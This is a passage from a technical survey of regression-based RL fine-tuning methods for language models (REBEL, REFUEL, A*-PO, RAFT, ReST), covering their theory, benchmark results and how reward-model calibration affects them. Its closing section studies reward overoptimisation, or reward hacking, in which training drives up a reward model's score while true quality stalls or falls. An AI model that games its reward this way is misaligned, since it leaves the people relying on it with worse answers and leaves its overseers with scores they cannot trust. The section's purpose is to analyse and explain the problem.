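At the start of a round both log-ratios are zero, so only the reward gap remains in the first bracket. The update is then RLOO with two samples, each serving as the other's baseline. The same holds for larger groups, because a response's average reward gap to the others is its RLOO advantage. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the general result that one gradient step on the squared loss over all pairs is a policy gradient with the group's mean reward as its baseline, which matches RLOO up to a constant factor.

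REBEL's update first differs from RLOO's at the second gradient step. As a pair's log-ratio gap approaches $\eta$ times its reward gap, the pair's gradient shrinks to zero, and it reverses if the policy overshoots. PPO's clipping can set the gradient to zero but never reverses it.

These later steps matter most when the samples are stale. If every sample came from the reference model throughout training, and a developer applied the policy gradient without correcting for that, each step would add 0.16 to B's logit and 0.14 to C's. B's lead would grow until the policy always answered B. Yao, Chen and colleagues give a very similar three-response case. The squared loss, fitted to convergence on the same samples, still gives the right ratios because its minimum doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. Real runs fall between one step and convergence. In the summarisation experiments, REBEL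 made four passes over each batch.

### Reward gaps against yes-or-no labels

DPO and REBEL both fit differences in log-ratio, but DPO fits them to a label that records only which response won. In the example, the pair A and B and the pair A and C would be labelled the same way, although C beats A by twice the margin between A and B. At the start of training, DPO pushes equally hard on both pairs, while REBEL pushes twice as hard on the second. If a pair is labelled consistently, DPO's loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, whereas REBEL's loss is lowest when the gap matches the difference in reward.

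Many labels together can still show the size of a gap. If labellers prefer C to B in 73% of many comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest at a scaled gap of 1, which is the correct value. With only one label per pair, the model has to learn the size from similar pairs.

Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with iterative DPO, which also samples fresh pairs and scores them but uses only the sign of each reward gap. REBEL's win rate on summaries was 7.9 percentage points higher with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points higher with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because iterative DPO ran with $\beta = 0.05$ and REBEL with $1/\eta = 1$, but it is closer than a comparison with ordinary, off-policy DPO. Because REBEL uses the size of the gap, it depends on the scale of the reward scores.

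Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. For example, different groups of labellers can together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases, Gao and colleagues replace the reward with a response's win rate against another sample from the current policy, and prove that REBEL approaches a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this setting, the proof requires training data that cover every competing policy.

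### What the guarantee requires

Gao and colleagues also prove a result that tolerates imperfect fits. Suppose one response in each pair comes from $\pi_t$ and the other from a base distribution $\mu$. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the mean squared error of the fit in every round, measured on new pairs from these distributions. Let $\kappa$ be the coverage ratio for samples from $\mu$, with any comparison policy $\pi^*$ as the target. With a suitable $\eta$, at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds falls short of $\pi^*$ in mean reward by no more than

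$$2M\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}{T}} + \sqrt{10\,\kappa\,\varepsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $M$ bounds the size of the advantages. If supervised learning works and the data cover a good policy, then REBEL finds a policy about as good. The theorem doesn't identify which round produced it.

The term with $T$ assumes that training starts from a policy that gives every response the same probability. In the summarisation runs, summaries had up to 53 tokens, so $\log |\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 570 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. One pass over 117,000 prompts in batches of 512 gives about 230 rounds. The term is then over $3M$, which makes it useless for these runs because $M$ is roughly the most there is to gain. The same proof works with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_0)$ in place of $\log |\mathcal{Y}|$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. For a KL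 of 30, close to what the trained summarisers reached, the term falls to about $0.7M$, which is still loose.

As evidence that the regression error is small in practice, Gao and colleagues point to the training loss of their largest summariser, which stayed low compared with rewards that mostly lay between −10 and 10. But a model that training left unchanged would also have a low loss if its two summaries had similar rewards, because its error equals twice the variance of the reward for each prompt. A fair test would compare the loss with twice the reward variance, not with the full range of scores. In the running example, the unchanged model's error is 0.88, but to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 against a policy that always answers C, with samples from the reference model, the error would have to be at most 0.0001. The paper's generation settings also list a sampling temperature of 0.1,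 and if training used it too, many pairs of summaries would have been nearly identical.

Coverage is harder to satisfy for long text because the ratio multiplies across tokens. If the comparison policy makes each of 53 tokens only 10% more likely than $\mu$ does, $\kappa$ is about 156. When the current policy supplies both responses, as in the summarisation runs, that policy must also keep covering the good responses in every later round.

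Taking $\mu$ to be best-of-n can improve coverage. With best-of-5 in the example, the ratio for always answering C falls from 10 to 2.4. In their later experiments, Gao and colleagues paired the best of five samples with the worst, which also widens the reward gap. They argue that the worst sample still covers the current policy, as the proof requires, but this is true only in the sense that the ratio is finite. Worst-of-5 returns C only if all five samples are C, which happens once in 100,000 draws, so the ratio for the current policy is 10,000. Good results with such pairs are therefore evidence for the method but not for the theorem.

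### The 2024 experiments

The main comparison used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, each with a reward model of the same size, and had GPT-4 compare 600 generated summaries with the human ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won and, where the paper reports it, the model's KL divergence from the supervised model.

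| Method | 1.4B win rate | 1.4B KL | 2.8B win rate | 2.8B KL | 6.9B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9 | – | 28.2 | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 28.1 | – |
| REINFORCE | – | – | – | – | 70.7 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | – | – | – | – | 74.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | – | – | – | – | 77.9 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 77.6 |
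| REBEL | 55.1 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 29.0 | 78.1 |

At the two smaller sizes, REBEL beat PPO by about three points. The lead is probably real, since the standard deviation between random seeds was about 1.4, but REBEL also drifted further from the supervised model. During training at 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL reached higher rewards than PPO but moved further from the supervised model, though towards the end the two had similar reward and KL divergence.

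At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL, PPO and four-sample RLOO are indistinguishable. Gao and colleagues ran REBEL themselves but copied the PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO results from other papers, so differences in set-up could easily outweigh a gap of 0.2 points. Two-sample RLOO is a more interesting comparison because it generates as many responses as REBEL but scored 3.9 points lower, although that score was also copied.

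REBEL has fewer settings to tune than PPO, but its results depend heavily on $\eta$. In the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, lowering $\eta$ from 1 to 0.7 cut the win rate from 70.2% to 59.9%, a much larger difference than that between REBEL and PPO. Raising it from 1 to 2 cut the win rate to 62.5% and reduced drift from the supervised model, with KL falling from 29.0 to 16.9. In theory a larger $\eta$ permits more drift, so the results probably reflect how well the optimiser fitted the loss more than where the minimum lay.

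On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL used less time and memory per batch than PPO or four-sample RLOO, and about the same as two-sample RLOO and iterative DPO. In image generation, REBEL improved faster than a clipped policy gradient at first and ended at a similar reward.

Gao and colleagues also trained two chat models. With OpenChat-3.5, they compared REBEL with APA, another method that fits log-ratios by squared error. REBEL scored higher on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten (8.06 against 7.43). On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, REBEL's rate was higher than APA's after correction for response length (17.3% against 14.7%) but lower without it (12.8% against 14.2%).

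The researchers changed the procedure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, paired the best with the worst, trained on all the pairs, and repeated this twice. DPO trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first round. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
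| Before training | 22.9 | 8.10 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 8.11 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 8.13 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 8.07 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 8.01 | 30.0 |

When trained on the same data, REBEL beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval but by only 0.5 on Arena-Hard. In later rounds, REBEL's score fell by about four points on Arena-Hard and slightly on MT-Bench, while its AlpacaEval score barely changed after the second round. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts.

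The settings make these runs a poor test of the theory. In the first round $\eta$ was one million, so a reward gap of 0.01 would require a log-ratio gap of 10,000. One pass over the data produces a far smaller gap, so the squared loss did almost nothing to restrain the policy. Each pair pushed the policy in proportion to its reward gap. The penalty $\gamma$ was also zero, and the main limits on drift were the learning rate and the single pass. The third round, with $\eta$ at 100, was the only one in which a reward gap of 0.01 would correspond to a reachable log-ratio gap of 1.

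### REFUEL: conversations with several turns

REBEL scores one response at a time, but in a conversation, an early answer affects what the user says next. Developers often train only on the last turn of conversations from a dataset, so the model learns to continue histories that another model wrote, although in use it has to continue its own. REFUEL, introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), adapts REBEL to this problem.

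REFUEL picks a turn at random and lets the current model converse with a simulated user up to that point. The model writes two responses at that turn and continues both conversations to the end. The reward model scores each complete conversation, and REFUEL fits the log-ratio gap between the two responses to the difference in final score. Randomness in the later turns makes that difference noisy, but it is correct on average. Because least-squares regression fits the average, REFUEL needs no value network to estimate how good a half-finished conversation is.

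The guarantee resembles REBEL's, but its bound grows with the number of turns, and the training data must cover the comparison policy's conversation histories as well as its responses. Gao, Zhan and colleagues also show that comparing responses from a shared history makes the fit easier. Any term that depends only on the history cancels, so the network doesn't have to represent it, however complicated it is. Standard analyses of natural policy gradient require the network to fit more.

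They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained models with the original on 500 conversations. In the table, RLOO, DPO and REBEL trained only on the last turn of conversations that the current model had produced.

| Model | Win rate at turn 1 | At turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 46.2 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
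| DPO | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 1 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on the model's own histories accounts for much of the gain. REBEL averaged only 46.7% when it trained on pairs and histories from the dataset. REFUEL's further lead of about two points is roughly one standard error for any single turn. In a second experiment, with questions fixed in advance, REFUEL led REBEL by 2.6 points on one dataset and 6.2 on the other, with more drift from the starting model on both. REBEL also beat RLOO in all four of Gao, Zhan and colleagues' simulated conversation setups, by between 0.3 and 7.2 points.

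### A*-PO: estimating the constant instead of cancelling it

Subtracting two responses removes $Z$, but it forces the developer to generate and process responses in pairs. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate the constant instead. Because $Z$ is an average over the reference model's responses, a batch of samples from that model is enough:

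$$V^*(x) = \beta \log Z \approx \beta \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Their method, A*-PO, computes this once for every prompt before training. It then samples one response at a time from the current policy and minimises

$$\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - V^*(x)\big]\Big)^2.$$

In the running example at $\beta = 1$, $V^*$ is log 2.326 = 0.844. The targets for A, B and C are −0.844, 0.156 and 1.156, which are the log-ratios of the optimum. Because the reference model stays fixed, further exact rounds would leave the policy at this optimum, whereas REBEL without its extra penalty keeps moving towards C.

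The theory behind A*-PO also assumes less about the network, which must be able to represent only the final optimal policy. REBEL's fits can succeed in every round only if the network can represent the improved version of each policy reached during training. But A*-PO needs a reference model with some minimum chance of solving every training problem, or its estimate of $V^*$ will be poor.

In their experiments, Brantley and colleagues depart from the formula by estimating $V^*$ with $\beta = 0.5$ but training with $\beta = 0.001$. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, $V^*$ is 0.72, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.28 and a target log-ratio of 280, which no policy can reach. As in the Llama-3 runs with REBEL, the loss then acts much like a policy gradient, with a baseline somewhere between the average reward and the best one.

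Brantley and colleagues also reran REBEL. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the MATH problems with a verifier and tested them on the 500 problems in MATH500. The memory figures are the peak share of GPU capacity used.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Hours, 7B | Memory, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 20.5 | 93% |
| GRPO, 2 samples | 58.0 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 78% |
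| REBEL | 57.8 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 14.7 | 99% |
| A*-PO | 57.8 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 77% |

The accuracies are too close to rank the methods, since the standard error on 500 problems is about two points. The differences in training time and memory are clearer. REBEL trained faster than PPO and GRPO but used the most memory at every size, because each update processes two responses together. When Brantley and colleagues moved to responses of up to 16,384 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory, and they dropped it from the comparison. A*-PO finished that test in 49 hours, against 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, with about the same average accuracy. PPO solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (55.0% against 50.8%).

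REBEL's memory advantage over PPO in 2024 therefore did not carry over to reasoning tasks. These tests are also not independent, because several of REBEL's inventors took part in them. The stated reason for leaving out RLOO was that REBEL had already beaten it, but in 2024 REBEL had only matched RLOO with four samples. The tests also used two samples per prompt, which is a small group for GRPO.

### Other regression losses

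Much of the later work varies how the loss handles $Z$ and which policy anchors the loss. Gao, Zhan and colleagues note that earlier methods assumed $Z$ was roughly constant or trained another network to predict it. Yao, Chen and colleagues analyse a loss from the developers of the Kimi models that replaces the $Z$ term with the group's mean reward, which in the running example is 0.6 instead of 0.844. The result is a policy gradient with a mean-reward baseline plus a squared penalty on each log-ratio, which discourages large changes in either direction.

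*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAPL, which uses A*-PO's loss but replaces the reference model with the policy that generated the samples. OAPL updates that policy only occasionally, in one case after about 400 gradient steps. Because the reference changes at each update, the loss doesn't keep the trained model close to the original one. The same is true of REBEL when $\gamma$ is zero.

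Ritter and colleagues, whose team also overlaps with REBEL's, compared OAPL with a version of GRPO that corrects for stale samples, using three sets of competition mathematics problems. OAPL was more accurate, although the comparison used the best score each run reached, which a developer would not know in advance. On programming problems, OAPL matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, while using about a third as many generated responses. It also improved pass@$k$ for $k$ from 1 to 256, so in this case improving single answers did not reduce the model's ability to solve problems given many attempts.

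Other groups have built on REBEL. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025) cites it as the motivation for a regression version of GRPO, which it applies to models that answer questions about video. It found that fitting the raw reward with an inaccurate $Z$ worked less well than fitting GRPO's group-based advantages. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) develops a more robust form of REBEL, because a learned reward is only a noisy estimate of the one behind people's choices, and the squared loss fits errors in the reward gap as closely as real differences in quality.

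## What each method needs the reward scores to mean

RAFT needs reward scores only to rank the responses to a prompt correctly. REBEL fits the differences between scores, so it needs those differences to reflect how much better one response is than another. An error in the size of a difference therefore harms REBEL, but it doesn't affect RAFT as long as the better response still scores higher. ReST applies one threshold to every prompt, so it needs a given score to mean the same quality on every prompt.

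### Changing the example's rewards

Changing the rewards in the running example shows what each method depends on. Doubling the rewards keeps their order but doubles the distances between them. Subtracting 1 from every reward for this prompt keeps the order and the distances but lowers the level. Raising only C's reward, from 2 to 3, keeps the order but makes the distance between B and C twice the distance between A and B.

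The table gives the resulting probabilities of A, B and C. The GRPO row instead gives their advantages in a group of four samples: A, A, B and C.

| Method | Original: 0, 1, 2 | Doubled: 0, 2, 4 | Minus 1: −1, 0, 1 | C raised: 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, n = 4 | 0.06, 0.59, 0.34 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| RAFT with KL penalty, β = 1, second round | 0.23, 0.12, 0.65 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.81 | unchanged | unchanged |
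| REBEL, η = 1, one round | 0.22, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.06, 0.33, 0.61 | unchanged | 0.14, 0.30, 0.56 |
| PPO, optimum at β = 1 | 0.22, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.06, 0.33, 0.61 | unchanged | 0.14, 0.30, 0.56 |
| GRPO, advantages | −0.90, 0.30, 1.51 | unchanged | unchanged | −0.82, 0, 1.63 |
| ReST, threshold 0.5 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | unchanged | 0, 0, 1 | unchanged |
| ReST, threshold 1.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | nothing passes | unchanged |

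Plain RAFT gives the same answer every time. Adding its optional KL penalty makes it sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because the amount subtracted from each score doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled. In the second round, the penalty is large enough to put A first with the original rewards, but C stays first when the rewards are doubled.

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\eta$ in REBEL or halving $\beta$ in PPO. A developer can therefore correct a wrong overall scale by tuning one setting, but no single setting can correct a scale that is too large for some prompts and too small for others.

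GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so it uses the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards but discards their overall size. This protects it from a badly scaled reward model, but it also means that a group of nearly equal responses gets as strong an update as one with a clear winner. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2.

Subtracting 1 changes the result only for ReST. At a threshold of 0.5 the filter now rejects B, and at 1.5 the whole prompt drops out of training. Adding 1 would instead let even A pass at 0.5, so the model would imitate its own unfiltered responses to this prompt. Gulcehre and colleagues rescale rewards to between 0 and 1, which cancels a shift that affects every prompt equally but not one that affects a single prompt. They also tried a per-sentence cutoff, which depends only on the order of the scores.

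Adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change PPO's optimum, but it can disrupt training until the value network has learned the offset. Dong and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant so that the starting policy's average reward was about zero. The constant was 4.82 for their 3-billion-parameter reward model and 14.4 for a 13-billion-parameter one. Both models were trained on the same comparisons, so the difference of almost ten points doesn't reflect the quality of the responses.

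Practical additions such as a fixed penalty can make absolute reward levels matter in REBEL, which otherwise doesn't depend on them. Gao and colleagues gave every summary that exceeded the length limit a reward of −1 in their summarisation runs. The smallest model's summaries averaged −0.51 before training, only about half a point higher. On a prompt where the reward model gave complete summaries low scores, an overlong summary could therefore outscore a complete one, and REBEL would train the model to prefer it.

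### What comparisons can establish

People's comparisons between responses to the same prompt can show the order of the responses' scores. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, they also show the distances, because a gap of 1 always means that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time. They can't show the level, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the reward of one reference response would determine the level. But each prompt needs its own reference, and ordinary preference datasets don't include one.

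ReST's threshold thus depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the comparisons don't determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model's raw score is not an absolute utility, and recommends judging the model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses such as safety gating, where a system acts on a single score. Filtering training data at a fixed cutoff is a similar use.

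Reward levels may still be roughly comparable across prompts in practice. A single network scores all prompts, so if it learns to add half a point for a clear explanation on some prompts, it may do the same on others. But the training loss doesn't require this. Levels would be more likely to be meaningful if the reward model learned from ratings on a fixed scale instead of from comparisons.

A subtler problem with distances between scores is that they measure differences in quality in units of labelling noise. This follows from the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a labeller perceives each response's true reward plus a random error, and that these errors follow the same distribution for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains the formula as a special case in which each response has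 a fixed quality and the perceived difference varies around the true one according to a fixed distribution.

A large reward gap means that people agree on which response is better, not necessarily that it is much better. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer a response without a typo to an otherwise identical one with a typo. The gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If only 60% prefer sound medical advice to plausible but harmful advice, because most can't tell them apart, the gap is 0.4. At the start of a round, REBEL would push about seven times as hard towards the typo-free response as towards the sound advice, while RAFT would treat both as wins regardless of the gap.

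### Calibration of real reward models

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match how often people choose each response. The usual measure is expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it by sorting the predictions into bins, finding the difference in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averaging these differences, weighted by bin size.

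In the example, the scores imply that 88% of labellers prefer C to A. If only 70% do, the correct gap is 0.85 instead of 2. Fitting the wrong gap at $\eta = 1$ would multiply the ratio of C's probability to A's by 7.4 instead of the correct 2.3. RAFT would be unaffected, since C still ranks above A.

The gaps between a reward model's scores can be well calibrated, at least after a correction. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots and tests them on pairs of responses from a benchmark. It converts a score gap $d$ into a confidence $\sigma(ad + b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted on half the data, and the calibration error on the other half was below 3%. This supports using the gaps, because $a$ is an overall scale that a developer using REBEL could absorb into $\eta$. But an average over a benchmark can hide prompts where the gaps are too large and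 others where they are too small. RewardUQ compared several kinds of reward model and found that size and the choice of starting model affected performance most, so a good result for one reward model may not hold for another.

*InfAlign* (2024) provides some evidence that calibration varies between prompts, though in a different sense of calibration, which is how closely scores match their ranks. It took ten prompts, scored 100 responses to each with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the scores departed from the ranks, by an amount that differed from prompt to prompt. The same gap in score can therefore mean a large move up the ranking on one prompt and a small one on another. RAFT avoids this issue by using ranks. The result doesn't show that the gaps mispredict preferences, because correct Bradley-Terry scores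 can also depart from the ranks. In the running example, the scores are evenly spaced but the quantiles are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.

Relying on ranks is a weakness when equally good responses get slightly different scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and by a margin larger than the spread among correct answers. Suppose a model gives "green" 5, "red" 3 and "brown" 2. The order is acceptable, but the margin of 1 is smaller than the spread of 2. REBEL would push "green" above "red" twice as hard as "red" above "brown".

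RAFT would also favour "green", and just as strongly if "green" scored only 0.01 higher than "red". REBEL would barely adjust the model for so small a gap. Because RAFT uses only the order of the scores, inflated gaps don't distort its training, but it treats trivial gaps the same as large ones, which over many rounds could reduce the variety of the model's answers.

Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on these prompts ranged from 67 to 91 out of 100. The best model on the full benchmark scored 81, below several lower-ranked models, so a model that orders responses well doesn't necessarily put sensible distances between their scores.

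The order isn't fully reliable either. On prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a particular letter, that same model picked the one correct response out of four only 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. RAFT also picks one response out of four when $n = 4$, though its candidates usually all come from one model. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with results from best-of-n. For PPO, accuracy was useful but not enough to choose a reward model, because results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. One possible reason for the difference is that accuracy measures only the order, which is all that best-of-n uses. Another is that PPO moves the policy towards text the reward model has not seen.

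A reward model can also favour text from a particular source. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those expected from human ratings of the language models, and found that the reward model overvalued some models' responses. If every response comes from the current policy, a constant bonus for that policy's style cancels within each prompt and affects neither RAFT nor REBEL. The bonus does not cancel when REBEL pairs the policy's response with one from a fixed dataset, or when ReST filters human translations and model samples together. CHARM reduced the bias by recalibrating the reward model on responses from two language models, and the improvement carried over to other language models.

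Score levels can be unreliable even when a model learns to predict an absolute quantity. Process reward models estimate, partway through a solution, the chance that it will end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they tended to overestimate this chance, and more so when a weaker model was writing the solution. Further training largely removed the bias. Where the bias remains, a fixed cutoff can be strict for one policy and lenient for another. ReST changes the policy every round, so the same cutoff could become stricter or more lenient over time.

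### When a program checks the answer

When a verifier gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to a wrong one, the order, distance and level of the scores carry nearly the same information. Correct responses rank above wrong ones, the gap between them is always 1, and a 1 means "correct" on every prompt. ReST's threshold therefore no longer depends on an arbitrary offset, and REBEL no longer depends on how well a reward model estimated the gap.

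The methods still differ in two ways. When every sampled answer is wrong, the scores tie, and RAFT, applied literally, would still fine-tune on one of the wrong answers. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all four attempts 66% of the time. ReST would drop the problem. A developer can add the same rule to RAFT, but the rule uses the level of the scores as well as their order. For REBEL, the size of the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers is still a convention. If the verifier gave −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, an exact round at $\eta = 1$ would multiply the odds of success by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

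The larger problem is that a verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a response with wrong reasoning can still pass. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of its attempts at a question with four options and guesses on the rest. All its sound attempts are correct, and so are a quarter of its guesses, which make up another 22.5% of attempts. The filter then accepts 32.5% of attempts, and 69% of those are lucky guesses. Filtering still helps by raising the share of sound reasoning from 10% to 31%, but the model trains mostly on reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer.

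The share of accepted solutions that are sound depends heavily on the format of the question. If the answer is a number that a guess would get right only 1% of the time, about 92% of accepted solutions are sound. Even then, two errors can cancel and still produce the correct number. The stricter filter described earlier guards against this by also checking the arithmetic and logic.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO have the same weakness, because they reward a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. Verifiers also make outright mistakes. Programs that extract a final answer from free text err often enough that Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item in their benchmark by hand.

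Another safeguard is to use the program's result to set the level and comparisons to set the order within it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. It groups the attempts at a task by outcome, compares pairs within each group and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. A penalty on large scores keeps them finite, because the fitted score of an attempt that won every comparison would otherwise increase without limit. The number of pairs grows quickly with group size, so a tournament-style schedule reduces the number of comparisons, from 28 to 20 for a group of eight. A careful solution can then outrank a lucky one with the same outcome, provided that the judge can tell them apart.

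### Preferences that no score can represent

All these methods assume that some set of scores fits people's preferences. This requires the preferences to be transitive, which means that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. A group can break this rule even when each of its members obeys it. For example, a third of labellers might rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the remaining third C, A, B. Two-thirds would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

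If labellers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. When the preferences are equally strong and each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, even though the labellers had clear preferences. With these scores, RAFT would choose among the responses at random, ReST would keep all of them or none, and REBEL and PPO would leave the starting model unchanged.

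The win-rate reward that REBEL uses in such cases comes from a preference model, which predicts the probability $P$ that people prefer the first of two responses. Gao and colleagues turn this into a payoff of $2P - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1, and average it over samples from the current policy. To fit the difference in reward between two responses, REBEL compares each with a third sampled from that policy.

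In the cycle, a response that people prefer two-thirds of the time has a payoff of 1/3. Against the reference model, which answers A half the time and B 40% of the time, the rewards are +0.10 for A, −0.13 for B and +0.03 for C. One exact round at $\eta = 1$ moves the probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to about 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. C's reward then rises to 0.07, because C beats A and A has become more common. A response's reward therefore changes with the policy.

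The only policy that no other policy beats on average chooses each response with probability one-third. Always answering A, for example, would lose to always answering C. Social choice theorists call such a policy a minimax winner. Successive rounds of REBEL can keep circling around it, so the guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds rather than the last one.

The data must also cover every competing policy, including one that always gives the least likely response. The coverage ratio is therefore one divided by that response's probability, which is 10 in the example but extremely large for real text. Gao and colleagues suspect that a condition this strong is unavoidable. They left experiments with preference models to later work.

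The extension's importance depends on how common such cycles are. Gao and colleagues point to the high rates of disagreement among labellers in language-model datasets, but disagreement doesn't always produce a cycle. If two of the three groups had ranked the responses A, B, C, the majority's preferences would have been consistent despite the third group's dissent, and an ordinary reward model could have represented them.

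## Reward overoptimisation: when a higher score stops meaning a better response

A reward model can rank responses well on average and still be wrong about the ones that training selects. A response may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selecting for high scores favours both kinds of response. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or reward hacking.

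### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose that the quality of responses follows a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error then contribute equally, on average, to the winner's score. In best-of-4, the winner's quality and error both average 0.73. In best-of-64 they both average 1.66, and in best-of-1,000 they both average 2.29. The error averages zero across all responses, so selection alone makes the winner's average error positive.

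*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

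For normal distributions, the share of a score's excess over the average that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, only a fifth of the winner's excess is quality. Quality still rises with $n$, so with errors of this kind the score overstates quality, but further selection never becomes harmful.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, change the outcome. Suppose half of all responses are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The table shows the share of best-of-n winners that are good when the reward model's errors follow a standard normal distribution and when they follow the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

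| n | Good winners, normal errors | Good winners, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 86% | 58% |
| 64 | 92% | 52% |

A good response scores 10 if its error is 9, and a bad one does if its error is 10. If errors are normal, one near 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one near 10, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. If errors are Cauchy, one near 9 is only 1.2 times as likely, so the response is good just 55% of the time. With Cauchy errors, winning scores become more extreme and less informative about quality as $n$ grows.

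A KL penalty does not solve this problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. For example, suppose one in $t^2$ of the starting model's responses scores above $t$. A policy could produce responses scoring above 1,000,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise match the starting model. Its mean reward would rise by about 1,000 at a KL divergence of only 0.02, though 99.9% of its responses would be as before. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

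These examples assume that errors are independent of quality, but real reward models also make systematic errors. If longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra text has stopped helping. This can happen even when the noise is light-tailed.

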